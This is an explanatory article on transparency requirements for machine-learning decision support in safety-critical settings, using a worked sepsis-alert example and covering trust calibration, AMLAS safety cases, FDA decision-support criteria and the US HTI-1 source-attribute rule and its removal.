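# Transparency requirements for machine-learning decision support in safety-critical settings

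## What transparency means when a model advises and a person decides

Machine-learning decision support is software that learns patterns from past cases and gives a person a prediction or recommendation, which the person may follow or set aside. Some of its uses are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong decision can cause death, injury or comparable harm, as when a doctor reads a scan or an air traffic controller spaces aircraft. Transparency here means giving a particular audience the information they need about a model for a stated purpose. A transparency requirement specifies what the doctor, controller, engineer or regulator must be told or shown. The subject draws on machine learning, safety engineering and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

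A person using a decision-support system has to decide how much weight its recommendations deserve, and this is harder with a learned model than with older software. A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote down. Training instead adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, and in a large model nobody can simply read the resulting rule from those numbers.

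### Advice and automation

Decision support differs from automation in who decides and who acts. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation systems into three levels. Decision support here means Level 1, where the user makes every decision with the system's support and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, while the user oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and the user monitors from a distance or is absent.

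The most familiar cases are in medicine. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), models that advise on medical images and diagnoses are now common, and the practitioner who receives the advice remains responsible for the patient. Models can also help to space aircraft as they come in to land. *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning*, from the European air-traffic research partnership SESAR JU, describes a tool that predicts each aircraft's speed on final approach and uses it to predict the gap needed at the point where the aircraft slows down. Better predictions allow tighter spacing for most pairs of aircraft. The software works out the spacing and the controller delivers it, and the European ATM Master Plan calls this kind of aid a "controller decision support tool".

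Keeping a person in charge makes the safety case depend partly on that person's judgment. The National Academies point out that relying on a doctor to make the final decision is at odds with much safety-critical engineering, which expects a developer to show before deployment that a system is safe without human intervention. A doctor who is supposed to catch a model's errors needs to know something about when the model errs. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

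### A sepsis alert in numbers

An example with invented figures helps to distinguish the terms. Suppose a hospital runs a model that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when it predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. The model alerts staff to 180 patients, 60 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 120 | 180 |
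| No alert | 40 | 780 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 780 of 900, or 86.7%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 60 of 180, or 33%.

The last figure surprises people who have seen only the second. Patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by nine to one, so a false-alarm rate of 13.3% among the 900 without it produces 120 false alerts, twice the number of correct ones. "87% specific" and "two in three alerts are false" describe the same model, but nurses will probably treat the next alert differently depending on which description they heard.

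### Why a low average error is not safety

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) follows general safety engineering in defining safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. An outcome is harmful only if its cost to people passes some threshold of severity. Risk is the expected cost, which can be calculated because the probabilities are known, even though the outcome of the next case is not. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that somebody could fill in principle, though perhaps not in practice, and it leaves the probabilities wholly or partly unknown. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat risk and epistemic uncertainty separately because harm often comes from conditions that no one expected, although some decision theorists hold that probability can capture all uncertainty.

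Standard training addresses only the first half. For a model $h$, inputs $X$ and true outcomes $Y$, the risk is the expected loss

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)],$$

where $L$ scores how far a prediction falls from the truth. Since nobody has the true distribution, training minimises the average loss over $m$ past cases:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i).$$

A model can do very well on this average and still be dangerous, for several reasons.

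The loss used to train a model usually measures prediction error, not harm to patients. The sepsis alert makes 160 errors in 1,000 patients, 40 missed cases and 120 false alarms, so its error rate is 16%. A model that never raised an alert would be useless, yet its error rate would be only 10%, from 100 missed cases. If a missed case counts as $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, the totals become $40c + 120$ for the alert and $100c$ for the silent model, and the alert is better when $c$ exceeds 2. The data don't determine $c$, so somebody has to choose it, and the staff who work with the alert have an interest in knowing the value chosen.

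The past cases in the data may also come from a different population than the patients on the ward, and the developer may have no way of knowing how the two differ. Even when the population is the same, the data may include very few patients of some kinds. For those patients, as Varshney and Alemzadeh explain, the output rests on assumptions built into the type of model, with little or no evidence to support it. The model's average performance barely reflects this problem because such patients are rare.

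A model's error rate can vary widely from its average when it is used on only a few patients. Suppose that the 60% sensitivity is exactly right and that misses are independent. A ward with ten septic patients in a month would have four misses on average, but about a one-in-six chance of six or more. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) concludes that for a diagnostic model used on only a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average.

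Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow four strategies from engineering to deal with what the average leaves out.

**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by not using hydrogen in an airship. In machine learning, this means using models that people can read and dropping inputs that have no causal link to the outcome. When Varshney and colleagues built a model at IBM to predict which employees would resign, its readable rules revealed a pattern that would not last because it came from temporary contract terms at a company IBM had bought.

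**Safety reserves** are the margin between the load a structure is designed for and the load that breaks it. Similarly, a model's developer can prepare for the worst plausible conditions. Suppose $\theta$ stands for what is unknown, such as the mix of patients at the next hospital, $R(h,\theta)$ is the risk of model $h$, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk achievable by someone who knew $\theta$. The developer picks the model for which the largest gap between these risks, $\max_\theta \,(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta))$, is small.

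**Safe fail** means that a system remains safe when it stops working as intended, as an electrical fuse does. A model can do this by declining to predict and passing the case to a person. This works only if the person has time to review the case, which is usually true on a hospital ward but not when a system must react in milliseconds.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training, posted warnings, and interfaces that steer users away from mistakes. Varshney and Alemzadeh add openness about code and data, and note that open code is not enough on its own because the data shape a model's behaviour as much as the software does.

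The four strategies depend heavily on transparency, though it is not a fifth strategy itself. A readable model protects people only if someone reads it, and a reserve calculated for one range of patients is of little help to staff who do not know that range.

### Who an explanation is for

"Transparency" covers several different activities, so a requirement that doesn't specify which one it means will be hard to meet or enforce. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) separates eight types by audience and purpose. The last column of the table applies each type to the sepsis alert.

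| Type | Audience | Purpose | With the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Debug or improve the system | An engineer looks into why the model misses patients on one ward |
| 2 | User | Grasp what the system does and why, predict it in unforeseen circumstances, build trust | A nurse learns which kinds of patient the model tends to miss |
| 3 | Society | Understand strengths and limits, overcome fear of the unknown | The hospital publishes the alert's record |
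| 4 | User | Check one prediction and, if need be, challenge it | A doctor sees which readings raised this patient's score |
| 5 | Expert, perhaps a regulator | Audit one decision in detail, especially after a failure | An investigator traces the stored data after a death |
| 6 | Safety testers and monitors | Test and monitor against safety standards | A safety team compares alerts with later diagnoses |
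| 7 | User | Feel comfortable and keep using the system | A reassuring sentence accompanies every alert |
| 8 | User | Take an action that the deployer wants | The text nudges staff towards the supplier's own blood test |

Types 2 and 3 call for a global explanation, a general account of how the whole system works. Types 4, 5, 7 and 8 call for a local explanation, an account of one particular prediction. A nurse might understand very well how the sepsis alert works in general and have no idea why it went off for the patient in bed six. EASA also ties the explanation to its reader, noting that details of a model's inner workings can be very useful to a developer but incomprehensible to a pilot, who needs relevant information in the time available.

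Weller's most important distinction is between an explanation's audience and its beneficiary. Types 1 to 6 broadly benefit society if the explanations are faithful, which for Weller means that they convey a true understanding and hide no important details. In types 7 and 8, the user is the audience but the beneficiary is the deployer, the organisation that owns the system and puts it into use. A difference between audience and beneficiary can be harmless, as when a nurse reads an alert for the patient's sake. It becomes a problem when the party who writes the explanation gains from the reader's compliance whether or not the advice is good.

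Weller cites a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues to show that people may comply even when the reason they are given has little content. Researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library photocopier to make a few copies. They succeeded in 60% of attempts when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". A deployer could therefore reassure users with an explanation that contains no useful information. The experiment involved a small favour between strangers and no computer, so it does not show how a doctor would respond to an empty reason for starting treatment, but it does show that acceptance is poor evidence of understanding. Accuracy does not fully protect users either, because a deployer can choose, from many faithful explanations of the same output, the one that best serves its own ends.

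Weller also warns against treating transparency as a goal in itself. If a self-driving car passed demanding safety tests and almost never crashed, it might make sense to allow it on the road without fully understanding how it works, much as society relies on testing for aircraft autopilots. This argument is weaker for decision support, because tests of the model alone leave out the person who acts on its output, and what that person knows affects the result.

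### Trust and reliance

Research on older forms of automation suggests that building trust is the wrong target for explanations, although designers often give it as their reason for explaining a model. It appears in Weller's second type and in EASA's list of what explanations should do for users. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does with the system, so it is measured by watching decisions, whereas trust is measured by asking. People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what they do. For example, a doctor may think highly of the sepsis alert but have no time to act on it.

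Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution, which is how much it changes when capability changes, and its specificity, which is how closely it attaches to a particular function or moment. If the sepsis alert worked well on surgical wards and badly in intensive care, a nurse whose trust matched its average performance would trust it too little on the surgical wards and too much in intensive care.

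Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review, which covered pilots and other operators of automated equipment, names the corresponding failures of behaviour. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor badly or decide badly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They also describe abuse, when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who remain. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse attracts less notice, but operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored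 how rare the condition was. The sepsis alert, with its 120 false alarms for 60 correct ones, is a candidate for disuse.

Staff who treat every alert as sepsis will treat 120 patients for a condition they do not have, and if they also assume that patients without an alert are free of sepsis, they will miss 40 who have it. Staff who ignore the alerts lose the model's help with the 60 cases it catches. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which cannot be achieved by raising or lowering trust in all of the model's advice. Staff need information that helps them tell the 60 true alerts from the 120 false ones, and a reason to keep looking for the 40 missed cases. Experiments on reliance test whether a given display provides both.

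Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust, by showing users a system's past performance, how it works and what it is for. Presentation can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. In studies they review, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Lee and See also suggest that where results depend on people relying on a system at the right times, a simpler, less capable system that its users understand may do better than a more capable one.

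## Writing transparency requirements that can be tested

A testable transparency requirement specifies who needs what information and when, and sets a measure and a pass mark. If a hospital's contract for a sepsis alert required only that "the system shall be transparent", no test could show that the supplier had broken it. Safety engineers derive testable requirements from the ways people could be harmed, and the resulting requirements may go further than the law demands.

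### From hazard to requirement

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. For decision support, the hazards listed must include wrong advice that a person follows and right advice that a person ignores. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* lists several techniques for finding hazards. In the Structured What If Technique, a group works through prompts such as "what if" and "how could". SHARD applies words such as "early", "late" and "omission" to the information that flows through a system. NHS Digital wants doctors and nurses to take part because engineers and safety staff are unlikely to identify the right hazards in time on their own.

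For the sepsis alert, a session of this kind might produce the following list:

- A doctor follows a false alert and treats the patient for sepsis while the real illness gets worse.
- A nurse who has seen many false alerts dismisses a correct one.
- Staff take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well, and the patient has sepsis.
- The hospital switches the alert on in its maternity ward, where nobody has tested it.
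- The alert misses more cases in one group of patients than in others, and staff don't know.
- A correct alert appears while every nurse on the ward is dealing with an emergency.

The team then asks what information would have led to a better decision in each case. A probability on the alert might have helped the nurse tell a strong warning from a weak one. A list of wards where the alert had not been tested might have kept it out of maternity. But nothing on the screen would have helped when all the nurses were busy, so that hazard calls for more staff or a second alarm elsewhere, not a transparency requirement. An explanation belongs among the safety requirements only if the team can link it to a harm it would help prevent.

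Once the team knows what information is needed, it decides who should receive it and when, and then chooses a measure, a threshold and a test. The test must include enough cases to show whether the threshold is met. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 60%, and the alert flags 60 of the 100 septic patients in the test. The true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 50% and 70%, so the result supports a claim of "at least 50%" but not the required "at least 60%".

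### Who needs what, and when

In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, Ward divides the problem into what to explain, when, and for whom. An explanation might cover the training algorithm, the logic of the model or of the whole system, a single decision, or the meaning of the model's internal parts. It might be needed during development, in normal operation, in cases where the model is known to do badly, or after an accident. Ward expects developers to need mostly global explanations, which help them find and correct weaknesses, and end users to need local ones.

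This works well for a nurse looking at an alert, but it does not cover the 40 septic patients the model misses. They trigger no alert, so the screen shows nothing for a local explanation to explain. The nurse can learn about them only from general information about which cases the model tends to miss.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, start with six reasons people want an explanation: clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in a prediction, consent and control, the ability to challenge a prediction, and continual improvement. They then match methods to people and purposes. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs a global explanation before anyone uses it, perhaps from an interpretable model or from the training cases that most influenced the model. A doctor deciding whether to act needs a local explanation at the moment of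 decision. This might be a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different about the patient for the output to change. An accident investigator needs both kinds of explanation but can wait for them.

Timing can rule out a method. One technique that McDermid and colleagues tried took a minute or two to run on a modest computer, which is probably fast enough for a hospital ward but too slow for a controller spacing aircraft. McDermid and colleagues based their six purposes on experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for studies to confirm the links between groups and purposes. Their matching is therefore a reasonable first draft for a hospital to check with its own staff.

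In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023), Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center reviewed 48 articles on these needs. Developers want to know about the data and the model's internal operations, such as its parameter weights and how inputs relate to outputs. End users mainly want to know why the system produced a particular result. They understand an answer best when it draws a contrast, such as why this patient triggered an alert and a similar one did not. Most methods that explain single outputs give them far more detail than they need. Experts such as doctors and controllers want explanations in the terms of their own profession. In safety-critical work, the information should arrive when they are not already busy.

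The review also found that people accept a system more readily when they know its limits and possible failures beforehand. The same information helps them catch errors. The review found that people are also more accepting when they hear that colleagues or experts trust the system, but this does not help a nurse judge whether a particular alert is correct.

### Safety cases and AMLAS

Developers in industries such as nuclear energy and air traffic control present their evidence in a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a body of evidence and a clear, defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test result, to support it.

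Paterson and colleagues work at York, where they developed a method called AMLAS for building the part of the safety case that concerns a machine-learning model. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the model.
2. Turn those into requirements that a model can meet or fail.
3. Show that the data are good enough.
4. Show that the training was sound.
5. Test the model on data that its developers did not use.
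6. Show that it remains safe once installed.

Their main example is a model that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The engineers start with the number of signs the car could acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. From this and other facts about the car, they derive a requirement that the model detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. They then translate this requirement, along with limits on false detections and position errors, into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of object detection. The model must reach that score in rain, fog and glare as well as in good weather.

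Developers can set transparency requirements at the second stage of AMLAS. AMLAS always requires them to set requirements for performance and for robustness, which is how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. Other kinds are optional, and NHS Digital advises developers to consider interpretability and explainability case by case. It warns that these "soft constraints" are harder to handle than performance, because their definitions depend on who is defining them and for which user, and the criteria may be largely qualitative. It recommends bringing engineers, clinicians and safety specialists together early. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question even for ordinary safety requirements, so a hospital can't look up the right pass mark for an explanation.

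Two medical applications they describe suggest that hazards are difficult to define in advance. One team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were a significant challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment and how the model could contribute to it. Another team applied the method to a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The team discovered a new hazard only after deployment, when the tool identified cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A list of hazards written before deployment is therefore provisional, and so are the transparency requirements based on it.

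*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a template for the part of an assurance case that deals with explanations. The developer has to show that the method explains the right thing faithfully, that the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, and that its format suits that audience. The paper applies the template to a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Both networks remain opaque, but specialists can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own reasoning.

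The evidence in this example is fairly weak. Ward and Habli cite the map and the structure of the system to support the claim that specialists can understand and check its output. A trial in which specialists with the map caught more wrong diagnoses than specialists without it would be much stronger evidence. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods in general have a valuable role in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves.

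### Five requirements for the sepsis alert

The stop-sign engineers worked down from a tolerable number of missed signs, and a hospital can do the same for missed cases of sepsis. Suppose its clinicians decide that, of every 100 septic patients, no more than 20 may go unrecognised after both the alert and the staff have done their work. Let $a$ be the share of correct alerts on which staff act, and $r$ the share of the model's missed cases that staff find for themselves. The number of unrecognised cases is then

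$$60(1-a) + 40(1-r).$$

If staff act on 90% of correct alerts, they miss 6 of the patients the model correctly flagged. They can then miss only 14 of the 40 patients the model failed to flag, so they have to find the other 26, or 65%. Suppose the clinicians also accept no more than 30 unnecessary treatments. Staff must then reject at least 90 of the 120 false alerts, or 75%. These three percentages become the pass marks for reliance in the table below. All the marks in the table are invented, and a real hospital would have to justify each one.

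| Subject | Requirement | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Staff have a one-page statement of the alert's sensitivity and positive predictive value, and of the wards where nobody has tested it | Gap between the stated figures and the results for the next 1,000 patients | At most 10 percentage points for each figure, and every untested ward listed |
| Confidence | Each alert shows a probability of sepsis | Gap between stated probability and observed frequency, in bands of at least 200 alerts | At most 10 points in every band |
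| Bias | The statement names any patient group in which the alert misses more cases | Sensitivity by sex, age band and ethnic group, with at least 200 septic patients in each group | The statement names every group more than 10 points below the overall figure |
| Predictability | After training, nurses can tell which patients the alert will flag | Predictions by 30 nurses on 20 past cases, half of which the alert flagged | At least 75% right on average, where guessing gives 50% |
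| Reliance | Staff who see the display follow right advice and override wrong advice | Decisions by 30 staff on simulated cases that include correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases | Act on 90% of correct alerts, reject 75% of false ones, find 65% of missed cases |

The requirement on reliance needs three separate marks because an average could hide a dangerous habit. Staff who obeyed every alert would score 100% on correct alerts and 0% on false ones, and staff who ignored every alert would score the reverse. Both groups would average 50% across the two kinds of alert, although they made opposite mistakes.

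The bias requirement covers only disclosure, so an alert that works much worse for older patients could still pass if the statement includes this gap. The hospital needs a separate performance requirement to limit the gap. A supplier could also meet the first four requirements and fail the fifth, because staff may have accurate information and still not use it well. If no display helps them catch 65% of the missed cases, the hospital has to find a better model or decide that it can't use this one safely.

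By contrast, a real contract might say, "The system shall give clinicians clear explanations that increase their trust." This doesn't specify which clinicians, so the supplier could test it on the two consultants who helped to design the alert. Nor does it specify when the explanation should appear or how to measure clarity. A hospital could measure only the trust, and a supplier might raise that by putting a reassuring sentence beside every alert, including false ones, which would meet the requirement but make the ward more dangerous.

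### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

A hospital comparing several products may want a common scale. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) propose one in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, developed mainly at the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos. The scale rates a system for a particular task on five dimensions: how well its performance is known, how well its bias and robustness are known, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Each dimension has four levels. At level 1, users get no real information on which to base their trust. Level 2 requires basic steps, level 3 systematic analysis, and level 4 a comprehensive account that also considers the person and the system as a team. A system must meet every criterion of a level to reach it.

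For transparency, the levels describe what users understand. Level 2 requires users to have a coarse idea of how the system produced an output, level 3 an approximate but faithful one, and level 4 an accurate one. A developer can establish that users have reached level 4 only by testing them. Steinmetz and colleagues regard level 4 as an aspiration for most systems, and a lower level may be the right target for a low-stakes task.

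They scored two systems as a demonstration. The first was ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-4, as a source of answers about nuclear science for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. The second was PhaseNet, a model that picks out earthquake waves in sensor data, as a tool for an analyst working on Italian earthquakes.

| Dimension | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
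| Performance known | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness known | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT scored only level 1 for transparency because users could not access its weights, even though it could explain its answers when asked. PhaseNet scored 3 for performance because its developers had measured its sensitivity on the target task and estimated the uncertainty (0.80 ± 0.05). The performance score reflects how well a system's performance is known, not how good it is. A sepsis alert that consistently missed 40% of cases could reach the top level if the hospital had measured this thoroughly. That makes sense for a scale meant to calibrate trust, but a buyer who read the score as a quality rating would be badly misled.

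None of the scale's dimensions measures how much users rely on the system. Level 4 comes close by requiring the developer to measure how well users perform their own task with the system, but users can do well overall and still habitually accept its rare, serious errors. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective, and they did not test whether reading the scores leads people to trust a system more appropriately. The scale is useful for finding gaps in what a supplier knows, but a hospital would still need to set its own pass marks.

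### Is proven accuracy enough?

Some philosophers and doctors think that much of the demand for explanation is misplaced, because a doctor who knows that a model is accurate is justified in acting on its advice. The philosopher Alex London made this case in 2019, and *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) sets out the argument. Doctors often cannot explain why their treatments work, and they frequently discover that something helps before they discover why. Citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew how it worked.

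An explanation can even mislead doctors. Dopamine increases urine flow, so doctors used to give it to prevent acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. Randomised trials later linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths. The mechanism was plausible, and only outcome data revealed the mistake. Weller similarly warns against treating transparency as a goal in itself.

Pierce and colleagues accept much of this for daily practice. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit is justified in using the most accurate tool available, even if no one can explain why it works. Accuracy justifies using the tool for patients as a group, but it cannot show the doctor when the tool is wrong about one of them. It is also known only for the conditions in which the tool has been tested. Pierce and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies lung disease partly by the type of X-ray machine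 that took the image. Such a model could be very accurate in one hospital and fail in the next, and no one could predict the failure from its record at the first.

The second hospital should test the model again, as a defender of accuracy might argue, and this deals with changes that people notice. Retesting doesn't help when a department replaces a machine and nobody thinks of the model, or when a disease is so rare that no test includes enough cases. An explanation might reveal the model's dependence on the machine before the machine is replaced.

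Two models can be almost equally accurate but rely on different inputs. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate. An analysis of which inputs mattered showed that the first gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second gave more weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues caution that a model that ignores gender is not necessarily less biased, and their comparison doesn't settle which network would do better in another hospital. But the difference in inputs gives a regulator a reason to ask about this, which the accuracy figures alone would not.

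Accuracy figures also depend on definitions that users may not know. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, which found 44 definitions of the condition. Most of the models were described as following the same international standard, but most of their versions of it left out urine output, the strongest predictor of outcome in that standard. A doctor who doesn't know which definition a model uses cannot tell what its accuracy figures measure, or what to do when it raises an alarm.

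London recommends that regulators restrict models to specific tasks for which tests have established their accuracy. Staff can follow that restriction only if someone tells them which tasks and patients the tests covered, so the case for accuracy supports the requirement to state a model's limits. It counts most against requiring an explanation of the model's reasoning with every alert. A supplier who wants to add explanations should have to show, in a test of reliance, that staff make better decisions with them than without.

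## Checking what regulators require

A hospital's own requirements add to what suppliers must already disclose by law, and that legal minimum is changing. The United States will drop its most detailed disclosure rule for models in health records on 28 December 2026. The European Union has postponed its main transparency duties to the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

### When US law treats decision support as a medical device

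The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be one. A company usually needs the agency's permission before it sells such a device, and selling without it is illegal. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support. Software escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

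1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a sensor. A continuous glucose trace is a pattern, but a single blood pressure reading is not.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgment. Software that advises patients fails this criterion.
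4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation. The FDA issued it on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January, making only a minor correction. The second version deleted references to time-critical decisions on two pages where they no longer matched the January policy. Time pressure still counts under the fourth criterion. The four criteria are binding because they are in the statute, but the guidance is not.

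Under the third criterion, software normally has to offer options, not a single answer. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The exception is narrow. In the FDA's examples, a program may predict a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the FDA treats the same program as a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

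### What a clinician must be able to review

The fourth criterion is the part of US device law that comes closest to a transparency requirement. To meet it, the FDA recommends that a developer give clinicians four kinds of information:

- what the software is for, who should use it, and for which patients;
- which inputs it needs, how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant, and how good the data must be;
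- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, including the general method, the data, and the results of clinical studies;
- with each recommendation, the relevant facts about this patient and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the inputs.

The description of the data should let doctors judge whether the data represent their own patients. The study results should identify any groups for which performance is untested or highly variable. The FDA also wants the most useful information first, with further detail available, so that the reader is not overloaded. Developers may meet the criterion in other ways, and some may need to test whether clinicians can use the information they are given.

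Two of the FDA's examples show how the criterion applies. One program uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. It meets the criterion because it compares the patient with similar people in its database and points out days with missing data. Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and clearly states its purpose and users. It fails because doctors cannot tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

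The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot meet the fourth criterion, however much it discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which can lead people to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the system gave no prompt. It adds that the bias grows when people must act quickly, since they cannot properly consider other information. The exemption has no legal basis if a clinician will probably accept the advice without checking it. The FDA does not set out the experimental evidence that time pressure increases the bias, which belongs with the tests of reliance.

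Developers have to meet the fourth criterion only if they want to avoid device regulation. If a developer tells clinicians too little, its software counts as a device, and the developer must meet the FDA's device requirements or face enforcement. This gives developers a reason to be open, but it has two weaknesses. Developers initially decide for themselves whether their products qualify, and the FDA does not examine exempt software before sale. The list of disclosures also applies only to software seeking the exemption. For urgent uses, where a mistake can kill within hours, transparency depends on the FDA's own review and the general rules on device labelling.

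### The 31 source attributes, and their removal

A separate US rule, HTI-1, covers models inside electronic health records, whether or not they are devices. It applies to health-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take full part in Medicare's programmes, so nearly all use it. Since January 2025, certified software supplied with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the descriptions must be in plain language and that users can reach them on the screen, by drilling down, or through a link.

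| Category | Number | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer and contact details; who funded development; what value the tool produces; whether that is a prediction, a classification, a recommendation or something else |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in the decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Tasks, situations or populations for which users should be cautious; known risks and limitations |
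| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data included or left out; use of demographic, social and health-status variables; how representative the data were; their relevance to the setting where staff would use the tool |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Approach to making the output fair; approach to reducing bias |
| External validation | 4 | Source of the outside data; who ran the test; how representative the data were; how the test worked |
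| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the original source; the same two on outside data; studies of the effect on patients' outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often someone monitors validity and fairness; results for both on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems of validity or fairness |

The list of attributes was long, but it did not guarantee good answers. For some attributes, including all those under external validation, the software could indicate that no information was available. A developer who had never tested a sepsis model outside the hospital that supplied its data could comply by saying so, which would still have been useful to a buyer.

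HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that ONC released on 26 October 2026, removes the requirement for source attributes. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review that the US Government Accountability Office sent to Congress in November, gives 28 December 2026 as the rule's general effective date. The old requirement stands until then. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that HTI-5 also removes developers' duties to manage the risks of predictive tools and to keep the source attributes up to date. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14.

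ONC's reasons changed somewhat between the proposal and the final rule. In the proposal, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In October, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the sets of attributes, known as "model cards", while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. In its general case for deregulation, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) adds that lower barriers to certification should increase competition and give hospitals more choice.

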